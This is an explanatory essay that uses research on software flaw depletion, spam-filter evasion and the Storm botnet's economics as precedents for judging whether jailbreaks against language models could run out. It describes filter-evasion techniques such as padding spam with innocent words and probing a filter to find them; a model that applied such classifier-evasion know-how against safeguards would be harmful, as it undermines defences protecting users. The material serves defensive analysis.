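# Spam, Antivirus and CAPTCHAs as Precedents for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaks

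## What would it mean for a supply of attacks to run out?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers find and block jailbreaks, then meet new ones, which raises the question of whether the supply can run out. Computer security has three long precedents in spam filtering, malware detection and the CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Defenders worked on each for decades without exhausting the possible attacks. One explanation for the progress they did make is that attacks came to cost more or earn less. Testing that explanation requires a clear idea of what "running out" would look like, a problem that research on software flaws has studied the longest.

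Spam is unsolicited bulk email, most of it advertising or fraud. It became a serious nuisance in the 1990s because sending one message to a million addresses cost almost nothing. Mail providers responded with filters, programs that sort incoming messages by their wording, origin and sender's past behaviour. A filter can err by letting spam through or by blocking a legitimate message. When a defence blocks a legitimate message, file, user or request, the error is called a false positive. Losing a job offer hurts the recipient more than receiving a stray advertisement, so false positives limit how strict a filter can be.

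Malware is software designed to damage, spy on or take over the machine that runs it. Antivirus companies began selling scanners in the late 1980s, and the early scanners relied on signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known malicious files. Malware authors responded with polymorphism, which automatically rewrites malicious code so that each copy looks different but does the same thing.

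A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites adopted these tests from about 2000 to stop programs from opening email accounts by the thousand or filling comment pages with advertisements. In early versions, visitors had to type out distorted letters, and in later ones they had to select all the pictures with a traffic light in them. The attacker needs a correct answer rather than a disguise, and he can get it from a program that reads the image or from a person he pays to read it.

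Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer requests in ordinary language, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that gets around these refusals for most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. Some developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for prohibited content. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor and update it. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone can run and alter a copy.

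### Variants, classes and the attack space

A variant is a single attack, such as one spam message, one malicious file or one prompt. An attack class is a group of variants that work for the same reason, so a defender can block them together. The attack space is the set of all inputs that would defeat a given defence, whether or not anyone has found them. Each new filter therefore has its own attack space, and nobody ever sees the whole of one.

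Depletion is a fall in the number of working attacks left to find in a system, caused by defenders finding its weaknesses and fixing them one after another. If a company replaces its filter with a better one, fewer attacks may work the next day, but this is not depletion because the company has changed the system instead of fixing weaknesses in the old one.

Whether that can succeed depends on how the attacks arise, and two simple models show the extremes. In the first, a program ships with 100 flaws, nobody adds new ones, and each month defenders have a 2% chance of finding and fixing any given flaw. The expected number left after *t* months is 100 × 0.98^*t*, which is about 78 after one year, 48 after three and 30 after five. Expected discoveries fall in proportion, from two in the first month to about one a month after three years. In this model, a falling discovery rate shows outsiders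 that the pool is shrinking, even though they cannot count the flaws that remain.

In the second model, the attacker has a generator that fills ten slots in a message. Each slot can take any of ten options and every combination works, so there are ten billion variants. A defender who blocks a million of them one at a time removes only one in ten thousand, too few for the attacker to notice. Blocking a single option in one slot removes a tenth. If every variant must also contain the same component, such as a link to a particular shop, blocking that component stops all ten billion. The difficulty of defending therefore depends less on the number of variants than on whether they share something the attacker cannot easily replace.

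Software flaws are closer to the first model. An attacker can write any number of programs that exploit one flaw, but they form a single attack class, and patching the flaw stops them all. Because the code of a given release is also finite, depletion should be most likely to appear in software.

### The evidence from software flaws

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) tested the pool model on vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider misuse a program) in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0. The data came from ICAT, an index that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintained. If a pool is draining, the number of discoveries per quarter should decay exponentially. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant decline for any of the four releases, and the Windows NT data were so irregular that the exponential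 fit failed. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities from all programs by the year in which they had entered the code. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

Combining all 1,391 datable vulnerabilities did produce a downward curve. Part of that slope is an artefact, since the data came from 1997 to 2002 and a program released in 2000 could not have contributed a five-year-old flaw. Even without correcting for this, the curve implied that half of the vulnerabilities would survive for about 2.5 years. Its exponential version had a time constant of 48.6 months, or almost exactly 2% a month. The pool of 100 flaws above therefore drains at about the fastest rate Rescorla could get from his data, and he could not rule out a true rate of zero.

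He drew a practical conclusion that many security researchers disliked. Publishing a flaw along with its fix leads to attacks on machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix, at a cost *C*pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless a malicious party finds the flaw too, in which case a period of secret exploitation adds a further cost *C*priv. If *p* is the probability of that second discovery, disclosure reduces the expected damage from intrusions only when

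*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If the pool of flaws is too large to exhaust, two people searching at random will almost never find the same one. Then *p* is close to zero, the inequality fails, and disclosure does net harm. The argument depends on both slow depletion and rare rediscovery (a second party independently finding the same flaw).

Ozment criticized both in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). ICAT often recorded the date a vulnerability entered its index rather than the date somebody found it, and people who report a flaw frequently test only the current version, which makes the flaw look younger than it is. A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter used the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, to trace each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over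 7.5 years to the version that introduced it. They found that 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Only one of seven models fitted their data acceptably, and it estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the period.

So the supply of old flaws was shrinking, but slowly. The median old flaw discovered had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release of that first version, which is close to Rescorla's most generous figure. Meanwhile, later versions had added 53 new vulnerabilities.

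Bad dates partly explain why Rescorla missed a decline that Ozment and Schechter found, because noise hides trends. But they can hardly be the whole explanation, since the errors that Rescorla and Ozment identified in the ages of flaws mostly exaggerate depletion. The length of observation probably matters more. In OpenBSD the statistical test first gave evidence of a decline at the end of the fourth year and reached significance only by the end of the sixth, whereas Rescorla had about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and slightly less on RedHat 7.0. He had nearly seven years on Windows NT and Solaris, however, and the likelier explanation there is that OpenBSD's developers put more work into hunting old flaws. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because a failure to find depletion there would have made it doubtful everywhere else, but finding it in the most favourable case does not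 as readily show that ordinary software behaves the same way.

In *Software Security Economics*, a later study, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined fixes for 292 vulnerability reports in Mozilla's products, 66 in the Apache web server and 21 in Apache Tomcat, and found no overall decline in the rate of fixing. Mozilla's rate did collapse after 2007, but they attributed this to developers having moved to a different code repository. Their result mostly does not contradict the earlier one, because they counted fixes to old and new code together. If programmers add flaws as fast as others remove them, the total rate stays level while the number of original flaws falls. The total may be what matters to a user, since a new flaw is just as useful to an attacker, but it is weak evidence about whether the original flaws are running out.

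### How often two people find the same flaw

How often people independently find the same attack also indicates the size of the pool. In the generator model, two attackers who choose at random have a one in ten billion chance of producing the same variant. If the pool instead holds 100 equally visible flaws, two people who each find one have a one in a hundred chance of finding the same one. Frequent matches therefore suggest that the pool is small, or at least that people search the same part of it.

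Ozment found 182 vulnerabilities credited to outside reporters in Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. In 14 cases (7.7%), two or three people had reported the flaw independently. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that a second party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Google's Android system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that is only two cases out of 57.

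These are the corrected figures. Schneier (2017) announced the first version of the paper that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. That version covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20% within a year. Some of its duplicates turned out to be repeat reports from one person or from Google's automated testing system, so the three researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those with two separate sources.

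Even the lower figure probably understates how often people find the same flaw. Second reports normally enter the records only if they arrive between the first report and the public fix, because people have little reason to send them afterwards. Criminals who find a flaw do not report it. The records are also incomplete. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own records credit only one of them.

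Rates this high are hard to reconcile with Rescorla's assumption that a second discovery is too unlikely to matter, but they do not show that the pool is small. Ozment suggests that searchers converge because they use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a program that handles security, and all look for examples of a new type of flaw once somebody describes it. Many people also find the most obvious mistakes in a new product at once. In the later data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which fits this explanation. Rescorla himself had allowed for a mixture in which people keep finding a few obvious flaws while a large hidden remainder hardly shrinks, in which case rediscovery could be common even though the pool depletes slowly.

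### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals they cannot see, and Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed applying it to software. A biologist catches some frogs, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. The marked share of the second batch is an estimate of the share of all the frogs that were in the first catch.

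For flaws, let two teams search the same program independently. The first finds 50, the second finds 40, and 10 appear on both lists. A quarter of the second team's flaws were already on the first team's list, so the first team presumably found a quarter of everything, and the total is about 200. In general the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two counts and *m* is the overlap. (Geer recommends a small correction for samples of this size, which brings 200 down to 189.) The two teams have seen 80 different flaws between them, so something like 120 would remain.

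The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some software flaws are much harder to find than others. If the program contains 80 easy flaws and 1,800 hard ones, the first team might have a 40% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one, while the second team's chances are 30% and 0.9%. On average, the first team finds 50 flaws (32 easy and 18 hard) and the second finds 40 (24 easy and 16 hard). Just under 10 flaws are found by both teams, nearly all of them easy. The teams would report the same numbers as before and estimate that the program has about 200 flaws, when it has 1,880.

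The estimate tends to be too low because easy flaws often turn up on both lists, which makes the overlap larger than chance alone would, and the estimate is calculated by dividing by the overlap. If *a* and *b* are a flaw's chances of being found by the first and second team, the expected overlap is *N* × (average *a* × average *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*). The covariance is positive when the flaws that are easy for one team are also easy for the other. Two teams with very different specialities could make it negative, and the estimate would then be too high. Geer passes on one remedy from research on design reviews, which is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. This works only if some flaws in every group are found more than once, which doesn't happen with the hardest flaws.

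A related method uses one search repeated over time. If each period's search removes the same fraction of what is left, the original number is *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found in the first and second periods. Geer suggests that the OpenBSD study is an example of this method. Its counts of 58 and 28 give about 112 old flaws at the start and 26 still undiscovered at the end, somewhat fewer than the 40 or so that Ozment and Schechter's own model implies. The estimate is only valid if the fraction found stays the same. If half of the searchers had stopped midway through the study, a pool too large for the search to noticeably reduce would have yielded 58 reports and then 29.

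### When attacking pays, and what rising effort can mean

Attackers do not need an inexhaustible supply, only one that is worth their while. Write *p* for the chance that one try succeeds, *V* for the value of a success to the attacker and *c* for the cost of a try. Attacking pays while

*p* × *V* > *c*.

An attacker breaks even when the cost of a try equals its average earnings. If one try in a thousand succeeds and each success earns $50, a try is profitable as long as it costs less than five cents. A defender can make attacks unprofitable by making them fail more often, making them more expensive to mount, or reducing what a success earns. Reducing earnings leaves every working variant of the attack in place. For example, a bank that blocks payments to a fraudulent shop doesn't prevent the spammer from sending any message, though it may make the messages not worth sending. But the spammer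 may continue by switching to a different product or bank. Moving to another target or method when one becomes less profitable is called displacement.

The cost of each attempt includes a share of what the attacker spent finding an attack that works. If the search costs $1,000 and the attacker can use the result 100,000 times before the defender blocks it, the search adds one cent to each attempt. If the defender blocks it after 1,000 uses, the search adds a dollar. Blocking attacks faster can therefore make them unprofitable even if the number of undiscovered flaws stays the same.

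Effort is therefore a poor measure of depletion. An attack that used to take an hour to find may now take a week because the supply is running out or because the defence is stronger. In the pool model, removing half of the flaws makes a search of the same quality take about twice as long. But if a filter stops 99 out of every 100 of the generator's variants at random, the attacker needs a hundred tries on average instead of one, even though a hundred million variants still work. OpenBSD's developers made changes of this general kind when they added protections to the way programs use memory, which reduced the harm a flaw could do without removing the flaw. Ozment and Schechter note that their counts do not capture such improvements. The counts also do not measure how many people were searching, for how long, or how skilled they were.

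Prices are also a poor guide to whether the supply of flaws is running out. The security researcher Dave Aitel, cited in a USENIX article (2019), has repeatedly argued that usable flaws are plentiful but people who can turn them into working attacks are scarce. If he is right, attacks can be expensive even when few of the flaws have been used up. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes a RAND Corporation finding that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day, a flaw exploited before the vendor knows of it, for almost any target. RAND also found that most of the cost reflects the exploit's value and short supply, with labour a smaller part. Prices can therefore rise because exploits are worth more to buyers, even if flaws are no harder to find.

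To tell whether attacks are running out or the defence has improved, an observer would have to keep the number and skill of the searchers constant and change the defence only to patch each attack as it is found. If each new attack then took more hours to find than earlier ones, and searchers increasingly reported attacks that others had already found, depletion would be the natural explanation. A jump in effort on the day a new safeguard goes live points to the safeguard. Developers of hosted language models change their defences often, so a longer search for a jailbreak this year than last is evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find, but it is evidence about depletion only if someone has also kept the older defence running and tested it.

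## Did spam filters ever run out of new spam to learn?

Researchers have been able to test the same spam filter on spam from different years, because old releases of SpamAssassin, a free and open-source filter, survive alongside an archive of spam that goes back to 1998. They can run a filter from 2002 on spam from 2010, or the reverse. These comparisons show that many individual tricks died out while spam as a whole continued, for reasons that depend on how filters recognise spam.

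### From hand-written rules to learned ones

People who received the first unsolicited bulk mail deleted it by hand. As the volume grew, some of them wrote short programs that rejected any message matching a fixed rule, according to American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* Early commercial filters worked similarly, using lists of words such as "Viagra" and "FREE Offer". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes two problems with these lists. Legitimate mail sometimes contains the same words, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra".

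The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind before he gave up. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a single rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and he got more false positives as he made the rules stricter.

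Graham's alternative was to have the program learn the evidence from examples. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had already proposed a filter that learned this way and treated one of its two kinds of error as worse than the other. Graham told USENIX that he had only invented a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

The method is naive Bayes. The program counts how often each word occurs in a pile of spam and in a pile of legitimate mail. If a word appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, its likelihood ratio is 20. To judge a new message, the filter multiplies:

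odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before the filter looks at any words. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent, even though words like "credit" and "card" tend to appear together.

Suppose the prior odds are even and a message contains two words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds are then 400 to 1 that it is spam. Now the spammer adds three innocent words, each eight times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each multiplies the odds by 1/8, so they fall to 400/512, or about 0.78 to 1. The message now scores as slightly more likely to be legitimate, so the filter lets it through, although the advertisement hasn't changed. Graham's own filter blocked a message only when the probability of spam exceeded 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Two innocent words are enough to get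 past that threshold, since they reduce the odds to 400/64, or 6.25 to 1.

Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others, and had it judge each new message by the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either spam or legitimate mail. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and produced no false positives. These figures are for one person's mail and a filter trained on that person's mail, which Graham considered the right way to train one. He worked with the programming language Lisp, so the word "Lisp" was strong evidence that a message to him was legitimate, and a spammer writing to a million strangers would not know to include it. One of the few spams that got through happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname. A provider that trains one filter for all its customers loses much of this protection.

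Paul Graham compared most earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that only breed resistant insects. He was more hopeful about filters that learn from examples, because they could change along with the spam. Once "V1agra" appears in mail marked as spam, it becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, since hardly anyone writes it in legitimate mail.

### The price of getting past a learned filter

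Spammers responded by adding innocent words, and researchers then began to measure how well this worked. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game. In their experiments the spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost one point for each word he added, so he would add up to twenty words to a message and leave it unchanged if it needed more. This is the break-even condition applied to a single message. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer knew the filter's exact weights.

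One of Dalvi and colleagues' datasets contained 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams, but all 481 after the spammer added his words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimated how likely each innocent-looking message was to be a spammer's easiest disguise for some spam. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164 spams, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

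The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the filter predicting exactly how the spammer will behave, so it is weak evidence about a spammer who chooses his disguise in some other way. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep playing. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam and he dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and he went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game went on.

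Real spammers do not know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that they do and studied how an attacker could probe a filter to learn enough to evade it. They measured the effort this takes in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages and tested them on 10,000 that arrived in the first week of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both to a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though some of it came from users labelling messages wrongly.

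They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The numbers in brackets show how many test messages the spammer had to send first.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from public texts, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

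Adding words picked at random from a dictionary made a spam more likely to be caught, because so many earlier spams had contained random words that the filters had learned to treat them as a sign of spam. The maximum entropy filter was better by the usual standard, missing 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false positive rate. But an attacker who could test it needed fewer words to get past it, because it gave some words very large weights, which made those words especially useful to find.

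Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams through, or one test for every hundred deliveries. If a filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many to be worthwhile.

Retraining was the only remedy they found effective. They disguised the spam in half of the test set, added it to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the spam blocked by 63% and 87% for naive Bayes, and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before any attack, and slightly more in three of the four cases.

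Lowd and Meek call these results preliminary, and the set-up favoured the filter. The attacker in the retest used the same list of 1,000 words and had no chance to search for new ones, and Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight by seeing what worked best on test data. But the experiment shows how a defender can block a class of attacks without seeing every variant. A thousand words make about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of twenty, yet the filter needed only a few thousand examples, because every variant drew on the same thousand words and retraining made those words less useful.

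### Which tricks disappeared, stayed and came back

The best record outside the laboratory comes from SpamAssassin, a filter whose rules each test for one feature of a message, such as a subject line in capitals, and add points if they find it. A message that scores above a threshold, usually five points, counts as spam. Each rule corresponds to one trick, so the share of spam that matches a rule over the years roughly tracks how often spammers used that trick.

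Pu and Webb used this method in 2006 to follow 495 tests through an archive averaging 38,889 messages a month. Of these, 236 (48%) went extinct, meaning that their matches fell to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 (13%) detected tricks that stayed in use to the end of the period, a pattern Pu and Webb called co-existence. The remaining 195 (39%) fluctuated or combined several patterns. Irwin and Friedman later repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, using 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. They classified 51% of their tests as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as complex.

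The two extinction rates are close, but that isn't strong confirmation. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own, and they used a different version of SpamAssassin on a much smaller collection. Their definition of extinction also includes tests that rarely matched anything, so some of the "extinct" tricks may never have been common.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, varied the filter as well as the spam. They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spams collected between 1998 and 2010, using only the rules based on a message's content and format. Most releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. The 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

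Some tricks became much rarer once a rule existed for them. After SpamAssassin added a rule for a malformed identifier that imitated Microsoft Outlook, its share of spam fell from 23% to 1%. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other tricks spread despite detection. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, rose from 1% to 5%. A public rule could also stay useful for a long time. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes one that matched 17.5% of the spam and no legitimate mail in a collection from January 2004 to May 2005, though the author chose it because it had been so successful.

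Guerra and colleagues take the declines as a sign that spammers noticed the new rules and adapted. That is probably part of the explanation, but developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick picked at its peak is likely to become less common even if spammers don't react to the rule. The sudden fall after the 2007 release is harder to explain this way, but we can't tell from a few releases how much of the decline the filter caused.

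Old tricks also returned. In 2010 there was an increase in spam that the 2007 release detected better than its successor did. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the gap and gone back to an earlier method. This is plausible because the successor had dropped 253 of the earlier release's 636 rules. Developers remove rules that no longer seem useful, and a rule looks useless once it has made spammers abandon the trick it detects. Dalvi and colleagues saw much the same cycle with innocent words.

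Image spam, which puts the advertisement in a picture so that text filters can't analyse it, came back for a different reason. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, dates the first trials to 2003 and 2004. Spammers made little use of the technique then because producing a different image for each message took too many resources, and they relied on sending their mailings quickly instead. By 2006 most filters were reacting too fast for that to work, so image spam became worth the extra resources and spammers returned to it. Princeton CITP's *Spam is Back* points out that it also burdens defenders, because analysing images takes far more computing power than analysing text.

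SpamAssassin's developers added new rules more slowly over time, but this does not show whether filters were running out of new classes of spam, as distinct from new variants. Guerra and colleagues' counts imply that developers added about 31 rules a month between the 2002 and 2003 releases, 17 and then 13 a month over the next two intervals, 19 a month up to January 2007, and only 3 a month from then until June 2009. The rate would fall in roughly this way if the supply of new tricks were shrinking, but also if volunteers had less time or relied more on evidence other than content. Meanwhile, 12% of the spam in the whole archive got past the first five releases and only the last caught it, and this type was growing from 2007 onwards.

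A more basic difference is that a software flaw stays fixed once patched, while a spam trick stays blocked only as long as the filter keeps giving it weight. The filter cannot give weight to everything without blocking legitimate mail. The closest evidence of depletion is that individual tricks became useless for years at a time. But some of them could become useful again, and there is no clear sign that spammers were running out of replacements.

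Spam may nonetheless change less than the arms-race image implies. Guerra and colleagues found that 41% of the messages in the archive were of a type that every release detected reasonably well. The oldest release caught 57% of these messages and the newest caught 97%. Many senders were evidently using old software or had never adapted. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) extended the record to 5.5 million spam messages over fifteen years and found repeated swings in format. The share of spam containing web links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012, with low points in 2006 and 2011. A filter therefore has to recognise new tricks while still catching old ones.

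### Judging the sender instead of the message

Spammers can easily change their wording, so mail providers looked for evidence that is harder to replace, such as the sender's record. Every message arrives from a server with an IP address, and a provider can count how much mail from that address its users delete, open or report. If an address has sent mostly spam, the provider can refuse its next message without reading it.

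In the naive Bayes example, a sender's record changes the prior odds. If 99% of a server's past mail was spam, the odds start at 99 to 1 instead of even, and the two suspicious words raise them to 39,600 to 1. The spammer now needs six innocent words instead of three. If 999 out of 1,000 past messages from a server were legitimate, the same two words leave the odds at about 0.4 to 1, and the message gets through. Reputation also reduces false positives, so a provider can be stricter with unknown senders.

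User reports keep these records up to date. Graham proposed giving each user a "delete-as-spam" button beside the ordinary delete button, and Lowd and Meek used data from Hotmail's labelling scheme. But a spammer can open accounts and file false reports. In an experiment with one open-source filter, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable.

A reputation is only useful if it belongs to the right sender, and the original design of email let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards deal with this:

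- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. Forwarding often breaks the check, because the forwarding server isn't on the list.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. The receiver looks up the domain's public key and confirms that the domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
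- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address the reader sees. At least one of them must succeed for the domain in the "From" line, and the domain's owner publishes what receivers should do with mail that fails.

None of these methods tests whether anyone wants the message. A spammer can register a domain, publish a correct list of servers and sign every advertisement. But he can't pose as a bank as easily as before, and the complaints he attracts now count against a domain he has paid for. He can get around this by taking over other people's computers or accounts and using their reputations, and spammers did move from sending mail directly to using networks of hijacked machines. They then need a steady supply of hijacked computers or accounts, which are harder to come by than new sentences.

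### A failed forecast, and spam written by machines

At the World Economic Forum in 2004, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted that spam would be gone by 2006. In May 2006, *The Fight Against V1 at gra (and Other Spam)*, a newspaper article, put spam at roughly 70% of all email. Gates was plainly wrong about how much spam would be sent, but the same article, as printed in the Taipei Times (2006), cited surveys showing that the amount reaching inboxes had at least stabilised.

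Both can be true because filters make the share of spam that users see much smaller than the share that is sent. If 700,000 of every million messages are spam and a filter misses 5 in 1,000, as Graham's did, 3,500 spams reach inboxes alongside 300,000 legitimate messages, so spam is 1.2% of what users see. If spammers send more, until 900,000 of every million messages are spam, the same filter lets through 4,500 alongside 100,000 legitimate messages, or 4.3%. As the volume of spam rises, filters have to keep improving just to hold its share of the inbox steady.

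Wang and colleagues report that spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 90% at its peak. They also cite a Kaspersky report that spam's share fell throughout 2012 to a five-year low, which led the company to describe spam as a dying business. Wang and colleagues disagreed and concluded that spam was becoming "more capricious". But their evidence is about what spam contains and how it travels, and a business can become more sophisticated while it shrinks.

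Language models have since removed one limit on spammers, the effort of writing varied text. Filters can counter added words by looking for lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that a spammer could defeat this defence by having a language model turn the list into sentences. Graham had also expected spammers to generate varied message bodies if filters began recognising exact copies. A present-day model can do both and can write a different, grammatical message for every recipient, which makes bad spelling and repeated phrasing less useful as evidence of spam.

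The rest of the message is harder to vary, because the message still needs a link, a phone number or another way for the victim to respond, and it still comes from a server and a domain with a history. Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would eventually reduce spam to a bland greeting and a web address, and that the filter's classification would then depend on the address. Better prose doesn't change the address, and it may have regularities of its own that a retrained filter can learn, as filters once learned to treat random dictionary words as a sign of spam.

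Whether machine-written spam gets through more often therefore needs to be tested by experiment. Counting the machine-written messages among the spam a filter has caught shows how widely spammers use the technology, but leaves out every message that got through. A fair test would send human and machine versions of the same offers, with the same links and from equally reputable servers, through the same filter, then retrain the filter on both and repeat the test with new messages. If the machine versions did better only before retraining, their advantage would last only until the filter was retrained, and a provider that retrained daily would have much less to fear than one that retrained every few months.

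## What made spam less profitable?

How far spammers can offset better filters by sending more messages depends on what each message earns. Until 2008, outsiders knew roughly what spam cost to send and what commission online shops paid on a sale, but they could only guess how many messages it took to produce a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured that number in *Spamalytics* by quietly taking over a small part of a working spam operation.

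### Twenty-eight sales

The operation was Storm, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers controlled by one criminal group. Infected machines called workers sent the spam, following instructions that other infected machines, called proxies, relayed from a few master servers. Kanich and colleagues let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and wrote software that altered the instructions passing through them. The workers then sent the spam they would have sent anyway, but with links to the researchers' websites instead of Storm's.

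One of these sites was a close copy of an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they clicked to check out. Kanich and colleagues counted that click as a sale, though they could not confirm that the visitor would have paid. In two other campaigns, Storm tried to spread itself by offering a fake electronic postcard or an April Fool's joke. The researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that only reported back when somebody ran it. They also excluded visits from security companies' automated systems, which follow links in spam to study them.

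| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |

Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. Some addresses did not exist, and many servers refused mail from blacklisted machines. Of the 40,864 worker machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% were on one widely used blacklist at some point. Most of these were listed before they began sending, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half.

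After that, one accepted pharmacy message in about 7,900 led to a visit, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. Filters blocked some of the accepted messages and readers ignored others, but the experiment could not in general separate the two effects. To measure filtering at some providers, Kanich and colleagues had added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to their Gmail accounts reached the inbox, compared with 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through 131 in 100,000. Only about a sixth of Storm's targets used the three free providers, and many smaller domains seemed to have no effective protection. Most of the buyers therefore probably had poor filters, and a further improvement at Gmail would hardly have affected Storm's income.

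### What a million messages earned

The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, or nearly $98 each. That is $7.86 per million messages sent. Online pharmacies usually paid spammers 40 to 50% of each sale, so at the higher rate the spammer earned $3.93 per million messages.

In the break-even condition, *p* is 28 divided by 347,590,389, or about one in 12.4 million, and *V* is a commission of about $49. Their product, the expected commission per message, is $0.0000039. Spammers who sent other people's advertisements charged a little under $80 per million messages, or about $0.00008 each, which is about twenty times the expected commission. Anyone who hired them for this campaign would have lost about $76 per million messages.

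Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so somebody was presumably making money from it. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising on their own account. In that case, the main cost was the labour of maintaining the botnet, which they guessed would take two or three good programmers. Their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaling up from that share, the campaign's revenue would have been about $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously, with half going to the spammers.

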